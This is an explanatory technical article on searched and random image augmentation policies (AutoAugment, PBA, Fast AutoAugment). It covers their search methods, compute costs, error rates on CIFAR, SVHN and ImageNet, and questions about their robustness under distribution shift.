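# Searched and random image augmentation policies (AutoAugment, RandAugment, TrivialAugment) and accuracy under distribution shift

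## Augmentation policies and the kinds of shift they are tested on

Data augmentation gets more out of a fixed set of training examples by altering them. In image classification, where a neural network learns to sort pictures into a fixed list of classes, the alterations are simple edits such as mirroring, cropping, rotating or changing the contrast, and each edited picture keeps its original label. *Soft Augmentation for Image Classification* (2022) notes that modern networks can memorize even large datasets, and a picture that seldom appears in the same form twice is harder to memorize. *AutoAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2018) also describes augmentation as a way to teach a network invariances, meaning changes to a picture that don't affect its class. For example, a mirrored picture of a cat still shows a cat, and a network trained on both versions can learn this. An engineer can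 also build an invariance into the network's structure, as convolutional networks do for shifts of position, but adding edited pictures can be less work.

An augmentation policy is the rule that determines how a training program edits its training images. People mostly wrote these rules by hand until 2018, when AutoAugment used an algorithm to find the rule by trial. RandAugment (2019) and TrivialAugment (2021) are much simpler and draw the edits at random. Researchers have mostly judged these policies by accuracy on ordinary test images, which closely resemble the training images. In use, classifiers often receive images from a different camera or hospital, or images taken through fog. A policy that raises accuracy on the ordinary test does not necessarily raise it on those images.

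### When the label survives the edit

Augmentation turns a training pair (x, y), where x is an image and y is its class, into (t(x), y), where t is the edit. Keeping the label y is correct only if t(x) still belongs to that class, which depends on the task as much as on the edit.

Cubuk and colleagues use differences in symmetry to explain why horizontal flips suit CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, but not MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. A mirrored photograph of a horse still shows a horse, but a mirrored 7 is no longer a proper 7. Rotation can also make a digit's label wrong, since a 6 turned upside down becomes a 9 but is still labeled 6.

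Whether recolouring a tissue slide preserves its label depends on the stain. Pathologists commonly use hematoxylin and eosin, which turn tissue purple and pink, and the exact shade differs between hospitals. Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, treat that shade as irrelevant to whether the tissue contains a tumour, so a program may recolour such a slide and keep its label. In immunohistochemistry, however, a brown dye commonly marks the cells that carry a particular protein, and the diagnosis can depend on how much brown there is. Changing the hue could make a positive slide look negative while its label stays positive.

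Whether an edit preserves the label also depends on its strength. *A Survey of Automated Data Augmentation Algorithms for Deep Learning-based Image Classification* (2022) calls label-preserving edits "safe" and gives the example of a vertical shift, which is harmless when small but can push the object out of the frame when large, leaving a picture of empty grass labeled "horse".

Violating the assumption that an edit preserves the label is probably less harmful than the digits suggest, at least for photographs. *Learning to Compose Domain-Specific Transformations for Data Augmentation* (2017) observes that many augmentation strategies in use violate the assumption, but that they usually turn a plane into an unrecognizable smear and almost never into a car. A smear labeled "plane" wastes a training example, which is less harmful than falsely labeling a 9 as "6". *Soft Augmentation for Image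 Classification* proposes weakening the label according to how much information the edit destroyed. The usual practice is to keep the label at full strength and avoid edits that go too far.

### Operations, magnitudes and policies

An operation is one image transformation, such as rotate, shear (slant the picture), posterize (reduce the number of colour levels) or equalize (spread the brightness values evenly). Its magnitude is a number that sets how strongly it distorts the image. Cubuk and colleagues use a scale of ten steps, and one of their policies shears a picture at 7 out of 10. A few operations, such as inverting the colours, have no magnitude. A policy specifies which operations the program applies to a training image, how often, and how strongly. In a searched policy, an optimization procedure chooses these settings. A random policy draws its operations uniformly at random and has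 at most a few settings to tune.

Take a CIFAR-10 photograph of a horse. It is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, and each pixel has a value from 0 to 255 for red, for green and for blue. A simple policy might treat it like this:

1. Flip. With probability one half, the program mirrors the picture, so that column 0 trades places with column 31, column 1 with column 30, and so on. Suppose it does. The horse, which faced right, now faces left.
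2. Crop. The program adds a border of four black pixels on every side, which makes the picture 40 by 40, and cuts a 32-by-32 window out of it at a random position. The window's top left corner has 9 × 9 = 81 possible positions. Suppose it lands on row 6 and column 3, counting from 0. The picture loses its top two rows and its rightmost column, and gains two black rows at the bottom and one black column on the left. The horse has moved up by two pixels and right by one.
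3. Posterize. The program keeps the first four of the eight binary digits of every colour value and sets the rest to zero, so that 256 levels become 16. A red value of 201 (11001001 in binary) drops to 192 (11000000). The magnitude here is the number of digits lost: losing none changes nothing, and losing seven leaves two levels per colour.

The label is "horse" throughout. On the next pass through the training set (an epoch), the program makes new draws, so the same photograph comes out differently. DeVries and Taylor (2017) give these flip and crop settings as standard for CIFAR-10 in *Improved Regularization of Convolutional Neural Networks with Cutout*. Together, the flip and crop yield 162 versions of a picture. DeVries and Taylor trained for 200 epochs, so with flips and crops alone the versions must repeat, which is one reason to want more operations.

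### The baseline

Flips and padded crops are also the usual baseline on CIFAR-10, so when researchers report that a new policy helps, they nearly always mean that it helps on top of these two. On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, the baseline of Cubuk and colleagues uses horizontal flips and random colour distortions, so a new policy has to improve on training that already includes some colour changes.

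Some baselines add Cutout, which DeVries and Taylor introduced. Cutout centres a square on a random pixel in each training image and sets every pixel inside the square to zero, which is roughly the average colour after normalization. The square measures 16 by 16 pixels on CIFAR-10, a quarter of the image, and 8 by 8 on CIFAR-100, which has images of the same size in a hundred finer classes. DeVries and Taylor chose both sizes by testing a range on a held-out tenth of the training set. The square can extend past the edge of the image, so it sometimes covers a much smaller area. Cutout is meant to imitate objects partly hidden behind others and to stop the network from relying on one telling detail, such as a head or a wheel.

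How to interpret a reported gain depends on whether the baseline includes Cutout. Cubuk and colleagues report separate figures for the plain baseline and the baseline with Cutout. In their CIFAR-10 runs, they apply the flip and crop first, then the searched policy, then Cutout. For SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, their baseline is normalization and a 20-by-20 Cutout. They don't mention flips, which would be unsuitable for digits.

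### Clean and out-of-distribution accuracy

*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) classifies test data by the joint distribution P(X, Y) of images X and labels Y. Test data are in-distribution if this distribution is the same in training and testing, and out-of-distribution if it differs. Clean accuracy is the share of in-distribution test images that the network classifies correctly, and out-of-distribution accuracy is the same share for out-of-distribution images.

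Augmentation might plausibly address covariate shift, in which the images change, so P(X) changes, but the correct label for any given image, P(Y | X), does not. Tamang and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained on dogs on grass and then shown a dog in a raincoat against a dark background. They distinguish this from semantic shift, in which new classes appear, such as a fox shown to a classifier trained only on dogs and cats. Transformations such as rotation and posterization cannot supply the missing class.

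Researchers train a network f once, then measure its accuracy on the standard test set and on a shifted one. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, call these accuracies acc₁(f) and acc₂(f), respectively. When a shifted set covers only some of ImageNet's classes, they restrict the standard set to those classes, because the comparison is fair only if the task is the same on both sets.

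### Synthetic corruptions and natural shifts

Taori and colleagues also distinguish synthetic shifts, which are made by modifying existing images to test robustness, from natural shifts, in which the test images are unmodified.

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, the standard synthetic test for large photographs. It applies fifteen kinds of noise, blur, weather effect and digital artefact, each at five severities, to ImageNet's validation images. CIFAR-10-C does the same for CIFAR-10, and *AugLoss* (2022) shows all fifteen corruptions on one picture of a horse.

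Synthetic corruptions are exactly defined, work on any image, and require no new labels. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) points out that researchers often use them as a stand-in for natural shifts because they are cheaper to gather. But they can overlap with the augmentations being studied, since both are programmed changes to pixels. Brightness and contrast, for example, are among both the operations available to AutoAugment and the fifteen corruptions of ImageNet-C. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the test corruptions and to declare it if they do, but they allow other distortions and standard augmentation. This leaves it unclear whether operations that resemble the test corruptions are allowed, and a gain on corrupted images means less if the policy included them in training.

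The mildest natural shifts come from attempts to recreate an existing test set. In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) built CIFAR-10.1 from about 2,000 new pictures, drawn from the same source collection as CIFAR-10 using the same keywords. One of them took the role of the original student labeller, and another that of the researcher who checked the labels. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built the ImageNet counterpart, ImageNetV2, from 10,000 Flickr photographs taken from about the same years as the originals, and paid online workers to check them under the original instructions. The aim in both cases was to avoid any shift. The shift that remains can't be written as a formula, which makes these sets a good complement to ImageNet-C.

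The harsher natural shifts considered here come from two of the ten datasets in WILDS, a benchmark that Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled with specialists in the relevant fields. In Camelyon17, the task is to tell whether a 96-by-96-pixel patch of lymph-node tissue contains a tumour, and the test patches come from a hospital that contributed nothing to the training set. In iWildCam, the task is to identify which of 182 animal species appears in a photograph from a camera trap (a fixed camera triggered by heat or motion), and the test photographs come from cameras absent from training. Both datasets are still in use, for example in *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025).

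Camelyon17 and iWildCam each have features that affect what a score can show. According to *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), the out-of-distribution test set of Camelyon17 holds 85,054 patches, but they come from ten slides from one hospital, so even a very precise score covers only a single change of hospital. The label refers only to the central 32-by-32 square of each patch. A flip keeps that square in the middle, but a shift of a few pixels, which is a routine augmentation, can move the only tumour cells out of it and make the label wrong. On iWildCam the usual score is macro F1, which is not strictly accuracy because it averages over species so that rare animals count as much as common ones. The cameras also differ in how often each species walks past, as well as in light, angle and vegetation, so the shift is not only a change in how the animals look.

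### Choosing on one distribution, testing on another

People normally choose an augmentation policy for its clean accuracy. AutoAugment searches for the policy that gives the highest accuracy on validation images, which come from the same pool as the training images. Gao and colleagues similarly describe older hand-made operations, such as random crops and rotations, as developed for in-domain performance. Since images from a new hospital or camera play no part in the choice, it is unclear why the policy should help there.

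A policy chosen for its validation score arguably should not be expected to improve accuracy under distribution shift. The score does not rise when a network learns to ignore something that never varies in the validation set, and it can fall when a policy removes a cue that predicts the label only in the training domains. In Camelyon17, stain shade correlates with the label in the training hospitals, so a policy that scrambled the shade might lower the validation score and still be the better choice for a new hospital. Gao and colleagues make a related point about flips. Animals face left and right in similar proportions at every camera, so mirrored images add variety that the training set already had and do little to prepare a network for an unfamiliar background.

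A policy that varies brightness, contrast, colour and geometry together might still help, because it could happen to cover whatever the new camera changes. It might also make the network better at recognizing animals in general, which would help on any reasonable test. If the benefit comes from overlap between the operations and the shift, it should be large on some shifts and absent on others. If it comes from a generally better classifier, it should appear on nearly all shifts, roughly in step with clean accuracy.

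## How AutoAugment searches for a policy

Cubuk and colleagues first fixed the form a policy could take, which left a finite but enormous number of candidates. A search algorithm then proposed candidates one after another. They trained a small network with each one, and the algorithm used the network's accuracy on validation images to guide its next proposals. The searches produced three policies for image classification, one each for CIFAR-10, SVHN and ImageNet.

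### The search space

During the search, a policy consists of five sub-policies, each a fixed sequence of two operations. Every operation has a magnitude and a probability of being applied. For each training image, the program picks one of the five sub-policies with equal chance and runs its two operations in order. Some later accounts, including *A Survey of Automated Data Augmentation Algorithms for Deep Learning-based Image Classification*, instead describe one pick per batch of images.

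AutoAugment chooses from sixteen operations. Fourteen come from PIL, a Python image library, and the other two are Cutout and Sample Pairing. The ranges given in pixels are for images 331 pixels wide.

| Operations | Effect | Range |
|---|---|---|
| ShearX, ShearY | slant the image along one axis | up to 0.3 |
| TranslateX, TranslateY | shift the image | up to 150 pixels |
| Rotate | turn the image | up to 30 degrees |
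| AutoContrast | make the darkest pixel black and the lightest white | no magnitude |
| Equalize | spread the brightness values evenly | no magnitude |
| Invert | replace each colour value with its opposite | no magnitude |
| Solarize | invert only the pixels above a threshold | threshold 0 to 256 |
| Posterize | reduce the number of colour levels | keeps 4 to 8 binary digits |
| Contrast, Color, Brightness, Sharpness | strengthen or weaken that property | 0.1 to 1.9, where 1 changes nothing |
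| Cutout | cover a random square with grey | side up to 60 pixels |
| Sample Pairing | blend in another training image and keep the label | weight up to 0.4 |

The search uses ten evenly spaced magnitudes for each operation, but a higher number doesn't always mean a stronger distortion. On the Color scale, the lowest setting gives a nearly black-and-white picture, the middle ones change little, and the highest gives garish colours. *RandAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2019) notes that some operations also have a random direction, so a rotation of the same magnitude can go clockwise for one image and anticlockwise for the next.

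Probabilities take eleven values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. One operation with its settings is therefore one of 16 × 10 × 11 = 1,760 possibilities. A sub-policy has two operations, which gives 1,760² or about 3.1 million possibilities, and a policy has ten operations in all:

(16 × 10 × 11)¹⁰ = 1,760¹⁰ ≈ 2.9 × 10³²

This figure counts many policies more than once. AutoContrast, Equalize and Invert ignore their magnitude, so their ten magnitude settings are identical. Any operation with probability 0 does nothing, whatever its other settings. Without these duplicates, there are 13 × 10 + 3 = 133 distinct combinations of operation and magnitude. Each can have ten non-zero probabilities, and adding "do nothing" gives 1,331 choices per slot. The order of the five sub-policies doesn't matter either, which reduces the count by another factor of about 120. Roughly 10²⁹ different policies remain,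 too many to test exhaustively.

### One sub-policy, step by step

Cubuk and colleagues illustrate the format with a policy from their SVHN search. Its first sub-policy applies ShearX with probability 0.9 and magnitude 7, then Invert with probability 0.8. The program draws separately for each operation, so an image that gets this sub-policy can come out in four ways:

| ShearX | Invert | Probability |
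|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 |
| yes | no | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 |
| no | yes | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 |
| no | no | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 |

Whenever the policy applies the shear, it uses a fixed magnitude of 7 on the ten-step scale. This is a shear rate of 0.21, which shifts the top of a 32-pixel image by about seven pixels relative to the bottom.

The sub-policy is one of five, so in each epoch it has a 0.2 × 0.72 = 0.144 chance of both slanting and inverting a given image. The networks in the search train for 120 epochs, so each image gets this sub-policy about 24 times. On average, the sub-policy slants and inverts the image 17 times, only slants it four times and only inverts it twice. It leaves the image unchanged about once in every two training runs.

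The order of operations in a sub-policy can matter because the second operation works on the output of the first. One sub-policy in the ImageNet policy applies Posterize and then Equalize, which spreads out the few colour levels that remain. Another applies Equalize first, so Posterize reduces the number of colour levels after they have been evenly spread.

### The search loop

A network's weights can be improved by calculus, since a tiny change in a weight causes a tiny change in the error. There is no tiny step from Rotate to Equalize. Cubuk and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm makes choices, receives a numerical score called a reward, and makes the choices that preceded high rewards more likely. The loop has four steps:

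1. Sampling. The controller, a recurrent neural network (one that produces a sequence item by item), writes out a policy as 30 choices: five sub-policies, two operations in each, and a type, magnitude and probability for each operation. For every choice it assigns a probability to each option, and the program draws one. That draw becomes an input to the next choice, so the second operation can depend on the first.
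2. Training. A small network, the child model, trains from scratch on images that the sampled policy has altered.
3. Scoring. The program measures the child's accuracy on validation images that it never trained on. This accuracy is the reward.
4. Updating. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization adjusts the controller's weights, and the loop returns to the first step.

Proximal policy optimization dates from 2017 and was a general method for reinforcement learning, unconnected with images. ("Policy" in its name means the controller's rule for making choices, not an augmentation policy.) Let A be the amount by which a reward exceeds what was expected, and r the probability of a sampled choice under the new controller divided by its probability under the old one. The algorithm increases the average of

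min( r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A )

where "clip" holds r between the two limits and ε is a small number, often 0.2. If a policy did better than expected, A is positive and the formula favours making its choices more likely, but once a choice is 20% likelier than before there is nothing more to gain from that reward. This keeps one lucky child model from dragging the controller far off course.

All 30 choices in a policy share a single reward, so a useless sub-policy sampled with four good ones also becomes more likely. Only repeated sampling can separate the useless one from the good ones. Cubuk and colleagues sampled about 15,000 policies for each dataset.

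The controller is not used after the search ends. Cubuk and colleagues combined the five policies with the highest validation accuracy into one policy of 25 sub-policies, each with a 1 in 25 chance of being picked for an image. The search never scores this combined policy as a whole. Combining policies adds variety, which helped in a separate experiment. They drew sets of various sizes at random from 500 good sub-policies and trained a larger network on CIFAR-10 with each set. Validation accuracy improved as the sets grew to about 20 sub-policies.

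Longer final training also lets a model benefit from more sub-policies. Cubuk and colleagues found that child models needed more than 80 to 100 epochs to benefit fully from five sub-policies, which is 16 to 20 epochs for each. One of their final CIFAR-10 networks trained for 1,800 epochs, or 72 per sub-policy. Their ImageNet ResNet-50 trained for 270, or only about 11 per sub-policy, but each epoch covered over a million images, compared with a few thousand for the child models.

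The search depends little on reinforcement learning. Cubuk and colleagues suggest that a genetic algorithm or even random search might improve their results, and the survey says they chose reinforcement learning mainly for convenience. The policy format has lasted better than the search algorithm. *Ctrl-A* (2026) notes that several search methods that need less compute kept the two-operation sub-policy.

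### Proxy tasks and cost

Training 15,000 large networks on full datasets would have taken far too much compute, so Cubuk and colleagues searched on proxy tasks with fewer images and a smaller child model. This model was always a Wide-ResNet-40-2, a fairly narrow network with 40 layers.

For its CIFAR-10 search, AutoAugment trained on 4,000 randomly chosen images out of 50,000, for 120 epochs. For SVHN, it trained on 1,000 images out of about 73,000 in the core training set, also for 120 epochs. For ImageNet, it trained on 6,000 images from 120 of the 1,000 classes, about 50 per class, for 200 epochs. Cubuk and colleagues used so few images because they found that, for a fixed training time, adding epochs helped more than adding images.

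Cubuk and colleagues put the search time at 5,000 GPU-hours for CIFAR-10, 1,000 for SVHN and 15,000 for ImageNet, where a GPU-hour is one hour on one Nvidia Tesla P100 processor. Spread over 15,000 child models, that is about 20 minutes, 4 minutes and one hour per child model. AIhub's *1000x faster data augmentation* (2019), a post by the developers of a faster method, priced the CIFAR-10 search at about $7,500 on rented processors, or $1.50 an hour. It priced the ImageNet search at $37,500, but 15,000 hours at that rate would cost $22,500.

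Few people need to run the search themselves, because anyone can reuse the resulting policy with almost no extra computation. TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, offers all three policies as presets. The computation needed for a search matters mainly to people with unusual images, such as tissue slides, who want a policy made for them.

The proxy is also the weakest part of the method, since the best policy for a small network on 4,000 images may not be the best for a large network on 50,000. In *RandAugment*, Cubuk and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by training Wide-ResNets of several widths at a range of magnitudes. Wider networks and networks with more training images did best with stronger distortions. The second result is surprising, because one would expect a small dataset to need more augmentation. They tentatively suggest that heavy distortion drowns out the signal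 when there are few images. AutoAugment's magnitudes are fixed once the search ends, so a policy from a small proxy task is probably too mild for the full task. Cubuk and colleagues had an interest in this result because they were arguing for a method without a proxy, but the trend is clear and each curve averages 20 runs.

A second worry is that the scores themselves are unreliable. Shrestha, Timofte and Ignatov (2026), in *Semantic Synthesis over Brute-Force Search*, scored thousands of augmentation programs after one epoch of training, then retrained about 40 of the leading ones per dataset for 20 epochs. On SVHN, the two rankings agreed fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.756. With the same type of network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the correlations were −0.024 and 0.024, so the early score was useless for choosing among the leading programs. These are single runs, and one epoch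 is a much cruder proxy than AutoAugment's 120. In the same experiments, accuracy halfway through the 20 epochs correlated with final accuracy at 0.84 to 0.92, though both measurements came from the same run, which inflates the correlation. AutoAugment's training length is probably less of a problem, but these experiments didn't test proxies with fewer images.

Shrestha and colleagues also warn against picking the best of thousands of noisy scores, because the winner tends to be the candidate whose score most overstates its quality. If all 15,000 policies in a search were equally good and their scores differed only by normally distributed noise, the best score would still be nearly four standard deviations above the average. Combining the top five policies makes the result depend less on one lucky score, but all five still come from the same extreme end of the scores.

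### What the search found

Cubuk and colleagues report that the CIFAR-10 search mostly selected colour operations, most often Equalize, AutoContrast, Color and Brightness. The ImageNet search also mostly selected colour operations, along with Rotate. On SVHN, the most common operations were Invert, Equalize, ShearX, ShearY and Rotate.

The published policies list every probability, so one can work out how often a training image undergoes each operation. For example, Invert appears in three ImageNet sub-policies with probability 0.6, and 3 × 0.6 / 25 is about 7%. The same sum for other operations gives these shares of training images:

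| Operation | CIFAR-10 policy | SVHN policy | ImageNet policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equalize | 17% | 16% | 41% |
| Invert | 1% | 30% | 7% |
| ShearX or ShearY | 3% | 41% | 2% |
| Rotate | 3% | 14% | 14% |
| TranslateX or TranslateY | 14% | 12% | 0% |

The SVHN policy is clearly different. Cubuk and Zoph (2018), in *Improving Deep Learning Performance with AutoAugment*, attribute this to the content of the photographs. House numbers often appear at a slant, which shears imitate. They also appear both light on dark and dark on light, so a digit is still recognisable when its colours are inverted. Recognising a number depends on its contrast with the wall, whereas the colour of an animal or object helps to identify it.

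This explanation is plausible for SVHN, but it came after the search and fits the other datasets less well. Cubuk and Zoph write that AutoAugment doesn't shear or fully invert CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images because the results would be unrealistic. Yet the published ImageNet policy inverts about one image in fourteen. Either some unrealistic images help, or the search didn't remove every operation that makes no difference.

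Other features of the policies suggest that the search had not come close to an optimum, since a near-optimal policy would probably use its slots better. Five of the 25 ImageNet sub-policies are exact repeats of earlier ones, which leaves 20 different sub-policies, five of them with double weight. Several sub-policies apply Equalize twice in a row, although the second application changes almost nothing. Each of the three policies has an operation with probability 0, and none of them includes Cutout or Sample Pairing.

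### Accuracy on ordinary test images

Cubuk and colleagues evaluated the policies by training full-size networks on the full datasets. The table shows some of the resulting error rates, in percent.

| Dataset and network | Baseline | Baseline with Cutout | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 3.87 | 3.08 | 2.68 |
| CIFAR-10, PyramidNet with ShakeDrop | 2.67 | 2.31 | 1.48 |
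| CIFAR-100, Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 18.80 | 18.41 | 17.09 |
| SVHN, Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 1.50 | 1.30 | 1.07 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 23.69 | – | 22.37 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-200 | 21.52 | – | 20.00 |
| ImageNet, AmoebaNet-C | 16.90 | – | 16.46 |

AutoAugment raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 76.3% to 77.6%, and AmoebaNet-C reached 83.5% with it. On CIFAR-10, its 1.48% error beat the previous record by 0.65 percentage points. This was a large improvement at the time, since the two records before it had improved on their predecessors by 0.18 and 0.25 points.

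On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the fair comparison is with the middle column, because the AutoAugment runs also use Cutout. For the Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-10, the gain over that column is 0.40 points, or 40 of the 10,000 test images. The gain is small but credible, because the CIFAR figures average five runs. Cubuk and colleagues also tuned the learning rate and weight decay of the Wide-ResNet, Shake-Shake and ShakeDrop networks for the baseline and kept those settings for AutoAugment, which if anything favours the baseline.

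The policies helped most where images were scarce. With only the 4,000 CIFAR-10 training images used in the search, AutoAugment cut the Wide-ResNet's error from 18.84% to 14.13%. A Shake-Shake network reached 10.04%, slightly better than the 10.55% of the best method that also used the other 46,000 images without their labels. With 1,000 SVHN images, AutoAugment cut the Wide-ResNet's error from 13.21% to 8.15%, while Cutout alone raised it to 32.5%. The search chose the policies using these same images, so there is no mismatch between proxy and task, and the gains are probably close to the best AutoAugment can offer.

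They also depend on long training. Shrestha and colleagues trained networks for just 20 epochs, using AutoAugment with the library's default settings. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 75.4% with AutoAugment and 76.6% with no augmentation, and on CIFAR-100 it was also lower with AutoAugment. On SVHN, accuracy was higher with AutoAugment, at 94.8% compared with 93.5%. An image can't receive all 25 sub-policies in 20 epochs, so the poor CIFAR results are consistent with what Cubuk and colleagues found about training length. Each figure comes from a single run, and the smaller differences could be due to chance.

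*Sample-aware RandAugment* (2025) reports 78.31% ImageNet accuracy for ResNet-50 without a search. This is higher than AutoAugment's figure, although the training setups may differ in other ways.

### Using a policy on another dataset

The CIFAR-100 result above already involves some transfer, because Cubuk and colleagues reused the CIFAR-10 policy instead of searching on CIFAR-100. They tested transfer more widely by applying the ImageNet policy to five smaller datasets, most of which require fine distinctions, such as between car models. For each dataset, they trained an Inception v4 network from scratch for 1,000 epochs, once with standard ImageNet preprocessing and once with the policy.

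| Dataset | Error, ImageNet policy (%) | Error, standard (%) | Relative fall in error | Classes | Training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-101 | 13.07 | 19.35 | 32% | 102 | 3,060 |
| Oxford 102 Flowers | 4.64 | 6.69 | 31% | 102 | 2,040 |
| FGVC Aircraft | 7.33 | 9.09 | 19% | 100 | 6,667 |
| Stanford Cars | 5.19 | 6.35 | 18% | 196 | 8,144 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pets | 11.02 | 13.46 | 18% | 37 | 3,680 |

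Error fell on all five datasets, and by the largest proportion on the two smallest. The Stanford Cars result beat the previous best of 5.9%, which came from a network pretrained on ImageNet itself. On this dataset, training with a policy of 25 sub-policies therefore gave lower error than pretraining on over a million photographs, though the two networks also differed in design.

The experiment doesn't show whether the ImageNet policy in particular was responsible for the improvement. It compares the policy only with weak augmentation, and almost any strong augmentation might help on datasets this small. Cubuk and colleagues did test randomized policies, but on CIFAR-10 rather than these datasets.

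When Cubuk and colleagues trained on SVHN with the CIFAR-10 policy, accuracy rose slightly above the baseline, but less than with the policy found on SVHN itself. They give no figures, but the result is evidence that the choice of dataset matters. A likely reason is that the CIFAR-10 policy inverts 1% of images and shears 3%, while the SVHN policy inverts 30% and shears 41%.

*Adversarial AutoAugment* (2019) reports a similar loss for a later method that updates its policy while the main network trains. A Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-10 had 1.90% error with a policy learned on CIFAR-10 and 2.45% with one learned on ImageNet. Moving a policy between networks raised error less. A ResNet-200 on ImageNet had 18.68% error with its own policy and 19.05% with one from ResNet-50. The transferred policies still did better than AutoAugment in both cases, so a poorly matched policy can be useful.

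Every error rate in the table measures clean accuracy. In all these experiments, only the policy came from another dataset, and the network trained on labeled images from the new one. The flower classifier, for example, learned from 2,040 labeled photographs and was tested on other photographs from the same collection. Researchers often say that such a policy "generalizes" to new datasets, which is easy to confuse with robustness to distribution shift.

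Under distribution shift, the network is not retrained: a tumour classifier that moves to a new hospital keeps the weights it learned at the old ones. A policy can therefore transfer well when networks are retrained on new datasets and still leave the classifier inaccurate on the new hospital's slides. Cubuk and colleagues also tested trained networks on shifted images, using CIFAR-10.1.

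## Cheaper ways to search

AutoAugment's search took a lot of compute because it trained a new network for each of about 15,000 candidate policies. A better way of proposing candidates doesn't remove the need to train a network for each one. Geng, Xu and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Data Augmentation Policies Using Augmented Random Search*, replaced AutoAugment's controller with a random search over continuous values, in which 30 numbers describe a policy. For each of several random directions, their program trains one child model with a perturbation added to these numbers and one with it subtracted. It then moves the policy along the directions that produced the highest rewards.

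Geng and colleagues report lower error than AutoAugment on every network they tried, for example 1.26% versus 1.48% for PyramidNet on CIFAR-10 and 22.09% versus 22.37% for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. But each step still needs two child models per direction, and they report no search time. Their algorithm also takes its reward from the "test set". If they meant this literally, the search had access to the images used to compute the final scores, and the comparison with AutoAugment is unfair.

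The methods that did cut the cost changed how a policy gets its score.

### Population Based Augmentation

Ho, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Population Based Augmentation* (PBA), trained only 16 child models, in parallel. Each model's policy contained two copies of 15 operations (AutoAugment's set without Sample Pairing), and each copy had a probability and a magnitude. These 60 numbers all started at zero. After every three epochs, the program overwrote each model in the bottom quarter with the weights and policy of a model in the top quarter. Each number in the copied policy then had a 20% chance of being replaced with a new value, and otherwise moved up or down by zero to three steps.

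A bad policy therefore wastes a few epochs instead of a whole training run. The 16 models train for 200 epochs each, or 3,200 in total, compared with 1.8 million epochs for AutoAugment's 15,000 models. Copying also works better than choosing at random. Ho and colleagues trained 250 child models with random policies and another 250 with random schedules, and it took more than 250 attempts for the best of them to approach the accuracy of a single PBA run.

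PBA produces a schedule, a policy that changes during training. On CIFAR-10, the magnitudes rose quickly and levelled off around epoch 130. Ho and colleagues stretched the 200-epoch schedule for networks that train for 1,800 epochs. PyramidNet reached 1.46% error on CIFAR-10, about the same as with AutoAugment. On CIFAR-100, PBA had lower error than AutoAugment with a Wide-ResNet (16.73% compared with 17.09%) but higher error with a Shake-Shake network (15.31% compared with 14.28%).

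Ho and colleagues suggest that a schedule helps because the network gets easy distortions first and harder ones later. They tested this by altering the schedule for a Wide-ResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10:

| Augmentation | Error (%) |
|---|---|
| Cutout only | 3.08 |
| PBA schedule | 2.58 |
| Same policies for the same durations, in shuffled order | 2.66 |
| Last policy of the schedule throughout | 2.76 |
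| A policy drawn at random from the schedule for each batch | 2.89 |

Shuffling the order raised error by only 0.08 points in a single run, compared with a standard deviation of 0.06 across the five runs with the original schedule. This suggests that moving from easy to hard is not the main source of the gain. The last two rows are better evidence that changing the policy during training helps, although they are also single runs.

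PBA's CIFAR-10 schedule uses Invert often, while AutoAugment's CIFAR-10 policy almost never does. Ho and colleagues suggest that a network may adapt better to Invert when the policy changes over time. A simpler possibility is that many policies work about equally well and each search happens to find one of them.

### Fast AutoAugment and density matching

Lim, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Fast AutoAugment*, score policies without training any network on them. They split the training images into two parts, D_M and D_A. They train a network on D_M without the candidate policies, then look for the policy that lets this network classify altered images from D_A most accurately:

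T* = argmax_T R(θ* | T(D_A))

Here θ* is the network's weights after training on D_M, T(D_A) is the set of held-out images after policy T has altered them, and R is accuracy. In practice, the search minimizes classification loss on these altered images.

Lim and colleagues call this density matching. They want augmented images to fill gaps in the training set, so the images should look like ones that could have been there. Comparing the two distributions of images directly for every policy is impractical, so they check whether a network trained only on unaugmented images still recognizes the augmented ones. If it does, the two sets are probably similar.

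They repeat the procedure on five splits and train one network for each. On each split, the program tries 200 candidate policies in each of two rounds and keeps the best ten from each round. Scoring a candidate requires no further training, so the program can test 2,000 candidates with only five training runs. The program chooses candidates by Bayesian optimization, which builds a statistical model of the settings that have worked so far and uses it to pick promising new ones.

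This objective doesn't reward variety. A policy that left D_A unchanged would score as well as the network does on unaugmented images, but it would be useless for training. Variety has to come from the rest of the procedure, which starts from uniformly random probabilities and magnitudes and merges the best policies from all the splits. Lim and colleagues found that accuracy kept improving up to 100 to 125 sub-policies, but changing the search depth or other Bayesian optimization settings made no significant difference.

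Fast AutoAugment matched AutoAugment's 22.4% ImageNet error with ResNet-50 and had a lower error with ResNet-200, 19.4% compared with 20.0%. On CIFAR-10 with PyramidNet, its error was 1.8%, compared with AutoAugment's 1.5%. Searching on the full dataset with PyramidNet itself, instead of on a small proxy task, reduced the error only to 1.7%.

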